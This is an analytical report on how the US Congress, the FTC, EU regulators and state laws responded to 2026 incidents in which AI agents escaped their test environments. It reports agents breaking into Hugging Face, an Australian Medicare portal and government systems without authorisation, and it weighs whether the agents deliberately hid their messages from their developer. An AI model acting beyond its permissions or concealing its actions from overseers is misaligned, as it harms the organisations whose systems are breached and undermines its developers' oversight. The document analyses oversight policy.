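In September, Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. He sent Altman 16 questions, due October 1, and called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not done more once researchers knew the agents were out of control. Hawley wrote that he was acting because of the findings OpenAI had published on August 26, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also complained that the company had blacked out important details. Senators from the other party also sent OpenAI questions, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

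Hawley's letter is good evidence that the incident led to the investigation, because he cites the report and acted about two weeks after it appeared. But he also cites three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. It's unclear from the letter how much the incident report influenced him compared with this much broader warning.

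The subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. Hawley argued that AI companies should pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. The senators who spoke at the hearing broadly agreed that voluntary measures were too weak. But it ended with no agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

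By early December, Congress had passed no new law on the subject. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will gain subpoena power on January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the technology and AI investigations that members say they plan.

### An inquiry that began before the incident

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. That was 71 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Someone who knew only those two dates would probably conclude that the attack led to the inquiry.

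Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported for Axios that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, place the start even earlier, before the unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, the FTC opened the inquiry "this summer". A start in June or early July would fit all three accounts, and would mean that news of the break-in can't have caused the inquiry.

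The incident may still have changed what the FTC asked for. On October 14, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents and safeguards. It also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies, which suggests it was interested more broadly in what the companies had told their customers. The FTC planned to make senior executives testify, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. An FTC investigation can end in civil penalties, but when the agency confirmed the inquiry, it hadn't said whether it had found any violation.

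METR is also under investigation, and the news broke on the day its president testified in the Senate. Regulators have good reason to check the work of an organisation that examines AI companies at their request. But small non-profits may become less willing to investigate the next incident if doing so leads to legal bills and a subpoena.

State officials responded directly to the Hugging Face attack. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the August reports. California's attorney general issued a subpoena at the end of September that also covered other incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Some states also require developers by law to report serious incidents.

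A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, the same day as the FTC's demands, accusing the company of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The lawsuit isn't a response to the break-ins, although news reports often mention the two together.

### Responses outside the United States

After surveying many risks in its July report, the UN's scientific panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief, in September, to the Hugging Face attack. The panel warned that agents may adopt goals of their own during training and hide what they are doing, and that safeguards may stop working once agents can understand and plan around them. Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, said researchers had long warned about the combination of a bad goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together in a real system.

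On the sidelines of the UN General Assembly, 22 countries then adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led the effort. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the declaration, which indicated a need for an independent supervisory body. It does not create that body or bind any company, so on the scale of responses it counts as a statement. But governments rarely create an international institution within a few months, and a declaration is often an early step.

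In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called on September 14 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A week earlier, the government had published an update on its AI plans that listed no bill on frontier AI. The break-ins probably didn't prompt the committee's inquiry, since such inquiries usually take many months, but they may have made its recommendations harder to ignore. By the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was calling for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI.

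Australia is the clearest case of a government that needed a warning and didn't get one in time. Its inquiry held a hearing 26 days after OpenAI reported the Medicare access, which is fast for a public inquiry. But with an earlier warning, officials could have used the 84 days before the report to check the portal and the agents' activity while the evidence was fresh.

### From a staff letter to a White House accord

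In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading American AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international arrangements that would let countries and companies slow AI development together if they needed more time for safety. They didn't ask for an immediate pause. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026), the signatories based the request on the growing use of agents to program and run experiments. InfoCom points out that such an arrangement would have to define what triggers a slowdown, who checks compliance, and when the limits end.

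Amodei took up the idea on September 12 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law, since competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking it. Altman, Elon Musk and Google's Demis Hassabis expressed support within hours, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών της τεχνολογίας*. President Trump rejected the idea the next day, writing that the government already had enormous power over these companies and that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong president.

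Trump's advisers were less united. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* describes almost daily meetings at which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and others discussed possible safeguards. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, wanted light regulation. In May he persuaded Trump to scrap a stronger version of the executive order that Trump signed in June. Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang later spoke to Trump and stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator.

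On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models, give an internal team the power to verify safety, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. Trump said the agreement was "morally" binding when asked whether it was binding, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal replied at the next day's hearing that companies could stop being morally bound.

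AI Central argues that the accord asks for nothing the companies weren't already doing, and points out that its 308 words contain no deadlines or penalties. The government has since added some deadlines. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording matches the summer's failures closely enough to suggest that they influenced the accord's content, even if they didn't lead to a law. Officials and journalists can check in January whether each company has met the deadlines.

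In October, after Anthropic's models used government systems without authorisation, the White House's new AI task force made a somewhat stronger demand. It told the whole industry to report incidents immediately and fix their causes, which Curi calls a mandate. If the task force can enforce it, another government agency shouldn't have to wait 84 days to learn that an agent has been in its systems.

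### The calls for binding limits

On November 30, the companies asked for much more than the accord requires. In his second essay, Amodei urged Congress to require risk assessments and independent audits, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and to let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work.

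Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued the same day for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, companies would have to prove their safeguards worked before passing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed Burnham's proposed pact. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article of December 2, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

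The same article reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. If so, the public statements were milder than what some staff were saying privately.

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company helps write rules that favour it over its competitors. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which large companies can afford and small ones can't. As a hypothetical example, an audit costing $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million.

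This objection predates the incidents. In 2023, when President Biden ordered the government to draw up tests for AI models, investors and start-up founders accused Google, Microsoft and OpenAI of supporting regulation to protect their lead, as Press Herald's *Big Tech wants AI regulation. The rest of Silicon Valley is skeptical* (2023) reports.

### Inside knowledge or self-interest

Anthropic has a lot to gain from the right rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It went public in mid-November, in the largest initial offering in history, two weeks before Amodei's second essay. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* adds that Amodei supported three bills to tighten American restrictions on exports of advanced technology such as AI chips, which would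 also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

But self-interest doesn't explain everything the companies did. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures that led to subpoenas and damaging headlines, and both delayed models they could have sold. Amodei asked for a legal power to block releases less than six months after the government had shut down two of his own company's models. He may prefer a law with clear conditions to another shutdown by letter, but such a law would still make it easier to stop Anthropic. The largest companies also want different things. Musk had praised Amodei's first essay but helped to stall the plan for an industry-funded regulator.

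The employees have seen models that outsiders haven't, so their views are useful evidence. But they are also a selected group, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to join a company like Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that the company sometimes gives up money or time for safety, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has little choice.

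Sacks's investment firm holds stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups, and some officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. His argument about fixed costs is still sound, but it mainly supports exempting small developers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made nearly the opposite complaint, that rules covering only the largest companies would let those companies write them. A complete exemption would also cover small models that anyone can download and alter, which have worried safety researchers for years.

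Officials can act without first deciding what motivates Amodei or Altman. Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help, and METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour during the most important week, so the evidence that agents can carry out such attacks is fairly independent of what either man wants. Their motives matter much more in choosing a remedy, and a legislator can accept the warning but have someone else draft the law.

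The companies' critics also include scientists who take the risks seriously. In September, members of the UN panel objected to the apocalyptic language of some AI researchers, particularly Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Joelle Barral, a panel member who works at Google DeepMind, said "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel laureate, complained that people talk as if AI will either destroy everything or hardly matter. Bengio wanted warnings to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. According to Gulf News, he saw little use in shouting about the dangers because people who disagree can shout just as loudly.

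The reaction in Washington partly supports both sides. Hawley quoted the researchers' most frightening estimate when he opened his investigation, so such language can help get a politician's attention. Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" the same month. It would have been harder for him to call the break-in at Hugging Face a hoax, because the victim and the company responsible had both confirmed it.

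## Legal warning channels in the European Union and three US states

In most of the AI cases so far, officials learned about a dangerous system because a company chose to tell them or because a journalist found out. The European Union's AI Act and newer laws in California, New York and Illinois require companies to report some of this information.

In the EU, three kinds of message go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Developers must notify the office when they have a very large model, and must report serious incidents. A panel of independent scientists can also send a qualified alert, the closest thing in any of these laws to a capability alert.

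### The computing threshold and the two-week notice

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their most advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 puts a model in this group if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act presumes it for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Engineers often estimate the number with a rule of thumb:

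C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of calculations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need about 1.02 × 10^25 calculations, just over the threshold.

Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition, or after the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so a notice can arrive before the model is finished and anyone can test its full abilities. But the notice gives the AI Office information about the model's size, not its abilities. The developer may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also add a smaller model to the group, on its own initiative or after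 a qualified alert.

A fixed threshold catches more models as computing gets cheaper. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the figure dates from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. If most notices concern models that are no longer among the most capable, the AI Office will have the false-alarm problem described earlier. Raising the threshold would reduce notices but also exclude models that became capable in ways other than longer training.

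### Serious-incident reports

Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

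The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but a voluntary code of practice does. The code's deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
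| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines are short, but they can't help while the developer doesn't know about an incident. OpenAI's agents entered Australia's Medicare portal in June, but the company didn't learn of it until August. Even with a two-day deadline, nobody would have had to report anything for at least six weeks.

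The code also asks developers to give the AI Office a report on each model when they put it on the market. The report describes the model's tests and safeguards and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It can alert the office to a dangerous ability before any harm occurs, but the developer writes it and normally submits it when the model is ready to sell.

### The qualified alert

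According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel of scientists can issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Article 51 conditions for systemic risk. Neither ground requires an incident or a product launch. The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It can include information the panel gathered on its own initiative.

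The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the rest of the procedure. Any member can start preparing an alert, but a majority of all members must approve it, which means 31 votes on the present panel of 60. Members need only a reason to suspect a risk, so a majority is easier to reach than it sounds, but the requirement could still block a useful warning. If 24 of the 60 independent experts suspected that a model could disable hospitals, the panel couldn't send an alert, even though most health ministers would want to know.

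Panel members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. That makes their warnings more credible than a company's, but it means they have no automatic access to the evidence. To get a developer's unpublished test results, the panel member in charge of a task needs the support of a third of the panel (20 members). The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the results from the developer.

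Only the member in charge and the two colleagues appointed to help may see what the developer sends. If a later alert relied on that material, the other 57 members would have to vote based largely on what those three told them. The rule protects trade secrets, and experts often rely on each other's reading of evidence, but a cautious member could reasonably abstain. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because an alert needs a majority of all members, not just of those who vote.

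The panel also depends on the Commission in practical ways. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly provide the panel's secretariat, so the body that receives the alerts also helps run the panel that sends them. Members are paid for tasks that the AI Office requests, but not for alerts prepared on their own initiative. A determined group can still send an alert that the AI Office doesn't want, but these arrangements make that more work than producing a report it would welcome.

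Once an alert is complete, the AI Office must process it and decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. It can ask for more information at any point, and the alert then doesn't count as complete until the panel has supplied it. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so the AI Office can decide not to act, in which case it closes the alert.

The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a developer's documents, but not when it closes an alert. The AI Office could therefore close an alert approved by 31 experts without explaining why to anyone, including those experts.

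### From suspicion to sanction

After an alert, the Commission can use increasingly strong powers. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it ask the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". Article 94 protects the developer's procedural rights, such as the right to be heard.

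The timeline below follows an invented alert about a model, already on sale in Europe, that seems able to break into hospital networks.

| Day | Step | Where the timing comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A panel member starts drafting an alert | Invented |
| 10 | 20 members support a request for the developer's test results | Invented |
| 24 | The AI Office approves the request | Two-week limit |
| 54 | The developer sends the results | Invented; the Commission sets the deadline |
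| 68 | 31 members approve the alert | Invented |
| 82 | The AI Office informs the member states' AI Board and decides to act | Two-week limit |
| 142 | Independent experts finish evaluating the model | Invented |
| 172 | The Commission asks the developer to restrict the model | Invented |
| 350 | The Commission fines the developer for refusing | Invented |

The law sets time limits for only two of these steps, both involving the AI Office's paperwork. If the length of hacking task that the best models can complete kept growing at the rate the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, it would have doubled by day 142. By then, the developer might already have replaced the model that the experts were evaluating.

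The process could be much faster if the panel relied on published evidence and skipped the first request. The Commission could also save time by acting without an alert, since it can use most of these powers on its own initiative. But *Regulating AI Agents* argues that occasional oversight suits AI agents poorly, because the Act assumes that a model's risks stay fairly stable after its release. That assumption fails for a model that gains new tools every few weeks, even if officials meet every deadline.

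The fine on day 350 would punish the developer for its refusal, not for the model's hacking ability. Article 101 allows fines for developers that deliberately or negligently break the Act's rules, withhold information, deny access to a model or ignore a measure the Commission has requested. A developer that honestly reports a dangerous ability and manages the risk well has not broken any rule.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine for these developers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. The 7% maximum mentioned in some press reports comes from a different part of the Act and applies to banned uses of AI, such as the apps that create fake nude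 images described in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### The Commission's first months of enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three weeks before enforcement began. OpenAI was already legally required to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet fine it for failing to do so.

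The Commission appointed the panel on June 1 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The regulation allows at most 60 members. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage. Most members work in academia.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2. On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models,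 so it no longer has to rely only on what the largest developers report.

The requests went to more than 30 companies and also covered possible copyright violations, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. They arrived 34 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the Commission had already been planning to use this power. When a question about Mythos came up earlier in the year, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, pointed out that answering such requests would become mandatory in August, as Agence Europe reports. The Commission would probably have sent requests to 30 companies within weeks of that date even without the incidents. The incidents probably affected the questions more than the decision to send them.

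The link is clearer for OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had voluntarily given the Commission documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. One was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of, since that containment had failed in July.

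On Friday, November 6, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that it did so because, although the companies had been sending incident reports, the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

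The Commission's request is good evidence of a response to incident reports, because the commissioner gave the incidents as the reason for it. It came 118 days after the Hugging Face attack began. The request is also evidence that the reporting channel worked badly, since the Commission had to ask for a basic count of events that developers already had a duty to report.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission as investigating both companies. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, saying that enforcement always starts with requests for information and mentioning investigations as a possible next step. She gave no indication of a fine. The Commission had therefore reached the second of five levels on the scale from statement to sanction.

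The panel's role is less clear. It held a special meeting on October 9 about models that had escaped their developers' control. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen spoke there about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that evaluate models. It also reports that the AI Office sent its requests on the panel's advice. The first requests went out more than six weeks before the meeting, so advice given there can't have prompted them. Panel members may have advised the AI Office during the summer, or the panel may have influenced only the November questions.

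The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on November 5, lists the October meeting but no qualified alert. The panel met again on November 23, in person for the first time, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. An alert could exist without the public knowing, because the regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential material, but doesn't list alerts among them.

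The panel also had little reason to issue a formal alert about the summer's incidents, because the AI Office already knew from the companies and the newspapers that agents had escaped from tests. Alerts would be more useful when only specialists have noticed an ability, but no public example has yet emerged in the panel's first year.

The AI Office may also struggle to respond to many alerts at once. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. They have to read the developers' notices and reports, the answers from more than 30 companies and any alerts from the panel.

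Virkkunen has also suggested that some of the industry's statements about human extinction might be marketing, and said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, cash.ch reports. Her second point is hard to dispute as a standard for products, but it gives developers a reason to describe their next models in softer terms, and the AI Office depends on those descriptions.

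### Models that never leave the company

The main legal dispute about the summer's incidents is whether the AI Act applies to a model that its developer never planned to sell, such as the OpenAI model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market. The text strongly supports this reading. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before that point.

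The Commission bases its broader view on Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. In guidelines from 2025, the Commission treated a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run. A developer that trains a model for sale could hardly meet its Article 55 duty if it ignored everything that happened before release.

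Each of these arguments is strongest for a different kind of model. If a company tests a model in July and sells it in September, the Commission can reasonably ask how the company managed the risks in July. That argument is harder to make about a model that is switched off without ever leaving the company's laboratory, because the company may never have become the model's legal "provider".

A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took a third position, that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On this view, the Hugging Face attack brought OpenAI's agents under the Act. This reading is practical, but the Act has no explicit rule that a model enters the market by escaping. A court may eventually have to decide, and Punto Informatico notes that the Commission's broad reading could lead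 to the first legal disputes with the companies.

Even if the official is right, the position gives little early warning. The Act would start to apply when an agent reached somebody else's computers, and by then the AI Office would be dealing with an incident. A company could still develop a dangerous ability for internal use without having to tell the AI Office. Companies have good reasons to use their best models internally first, particularly to speed up their own research, and internal models often have more access to company systems and fewer safeguards than the versions customers get.

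If lawmakers agreed, the Commission could require the two-week notice under Article 52 for every model above the computing threshold, whether or not the developer intended to sell it. The AI Office would then at least know that each model existed. California already goes further for internal models.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue of more than $500 million.

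A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- theft of a model, or unauthorised access or changes to it, that results in death or injury
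- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires a specific act by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

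Under this definition, OpenAI may not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face to California. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining ground is deception, which counts only outside a test designed to produce it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so deception by the agents could count. If they deliberately hid their messages from OpenAI, a lawyer could argue that the attack qualified, but another could respond that they were looking for test answers and never tried to mislead the company. Because the law is meant to inform the state about loss of control, it should be clearer whether it covers one of the best-known examples.

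SB 53's other reporting duty comes closer to a capability alert. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, whether or not there has been an accident or a product launch. If a company concluded that an unreleased model could attack a power grid on its own, the state should learn about it in the next summary.

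The summaries share some weaknesses with system cards, since the company does the assessment and decides what to include. They can also come too late when a model is improving quickly. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after suspecting that it had reached the company's Critical level, so a quarterly summary could have described the danger after customers already had the model.

The law also bars companies from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks if they tell the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger. California can therefore learn about an ability that managers have played down. This protection would have little effect in a case like OpenAI's June alert, when the staff who saw the warning decided that it didn't require action.

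The California office that receives warnings has much less power than its counterpart in Brussels. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and can pass information to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't let it recall a model or order new safeguards. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million for the same company. Bad publicity and lawsuits are probably stronger reasons for a developer to comply with SB 53 than the fine.

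SB 53 adds some legal force to companies' own if-then policies. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can penalise a company that doesn't follow its own framework. Anthropic's old pledge to pause would have had more force under such a law. But a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law would have required Anthropic only to explain why it dropped the pledge, which it did anyway.

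### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
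| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The shorter deadline in New York will matter most during an ongoing cyberattack, when another possible victim could use the warning. But after three days, a developer often doesn't know what its agents did. OpenAI needed about a month and a half after the Hugging Face attack to publish a full account. New York should therefore expect early reports to be incomplete and sometimes wrong, and its new office will need staff who can follow up.

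New York's Department of Financial Services already requires banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so it has experience with rushed reports from companies. An emergency office is used to responding quickly to disasters, but it has less reason to know how to question a company about a software test.

Illinois has adopted a similar framework in SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as the inspiration for both states' laws. If other states keep copying California, developers will be able to use much the same reporting process in each of them, but a gap in California's definitions could also spread.

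These laws put the legal duty on the sender of a report. None requires a state to investigate when a report arrives, whereas the suspended American methane rule would have required operators to do so. In the four-link chain, the laws improve delivery but leave the decision to act almost entirely to the recipient.

### What the state reports have led to

SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public records requests, so nobody outside the California government can say how many it has received. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregate report on critical safety incidents each year. These reports will give some idea of how developers interpret the law's four categories of incident. If very few incidents are reported for 2026, when several companies admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems,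 the law's definition of a critical safety incident is probably too narrow.

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September over several incidents. The incidents were already public by then, so the subpoena doesn't show that a confidential report reached him or changed what he did. New York's duties haven't started, so no violations are possible yet.

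Ziosi defends SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that lawmakers lack. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. Later laws can then build on what the state learns. This is a sensible answer to the evidence dilemma that the International AI Safety Report describes.

Checking is the less developed part of California's system. Ziosi wants the state to improve its ability to evaluate models and to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. It still has to work out how detailed companies' frameworks must be and how to sort the incident reports it receives. One co-author who helped to analyse the law has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to send them.

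A confidential summary can still be useful if the right official reads it. But the company will usually know far more about the model than that official does, and if it describes its internal risks as low, California's emergency office can't test the model on its own authority. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and appoint experts to check such a claim, though perhaps not for the internal models that California's summaries cover.

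## Courts: fake evidence, invented citations and knowledge of risk

A court can act only after somebody brings it a dispute, whereas California's emergency office can read a developer's report even if nobody has been harmed. In American federal courts, the person suing must also have suffered a real injury or face an imminent one, so nobody can sue over METR's chart alone. A Brazilian judge can use a satellite image to help decide who cleared a piece of forest, but only after somebody has filed a case.

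One side in a lawsuit can present a warning about AI as evidence, or judges on a committee that helps write the rules for trials can respond to it themselves. The committee can write a rule before anyone has been harmed, but its judges still tend to want examples from real cases.

### AI evidence without an expert

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a panel of judges and lawyers chaired by Jesse Furman, a federal judge in Manhattan, proposes changes to the rules of evidence in American federal courts. It has been studying AI since 2023 and has identified two dangers (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). A party may openly present an AI system's conclusion that turns out to be unreliable, or may present a deepfake, which is a fabricated recording or document that passes for a real one.

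Rule 702 requires an expert witness's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. But a party might avoid these requirements by presenting a computer's conclusion without an expert. For example, somebody who ran a facial recognition program could report a match without knowing how the program works. The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 requirements to the output of such programs.

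The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three commenters supported it without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it.

Many objected to the term "machine-generated evidence". WLF (2026), a legal group that favours free markets, pointed out that it literally covers any computer printout. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the trial lawyers' association worried about the effect on surveillance footage and location data, which courts routinely admit, and others thought the cost of experts would hurt poorer litigants.

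Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. The Justice Department said it had not appeared in court, but federal public defenders said they were already seeing it in criminal cases. The defenders did not object to software that only copies a phone's contents, but some tools also infer relationships from those contents, and a judge could admit those inferences without testing their reliability. Grimm and Grossman (2026) had not planned to comment but wrote in support of the rule after seeing how many comments were negative.

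In May 2026, the committee produced a better draft. It refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines, and normally requires an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced its result. The committee decided to consult specialists in the autumn before publishing it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule was now more than three years from taking effect.

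### A deepfake rule in reserve

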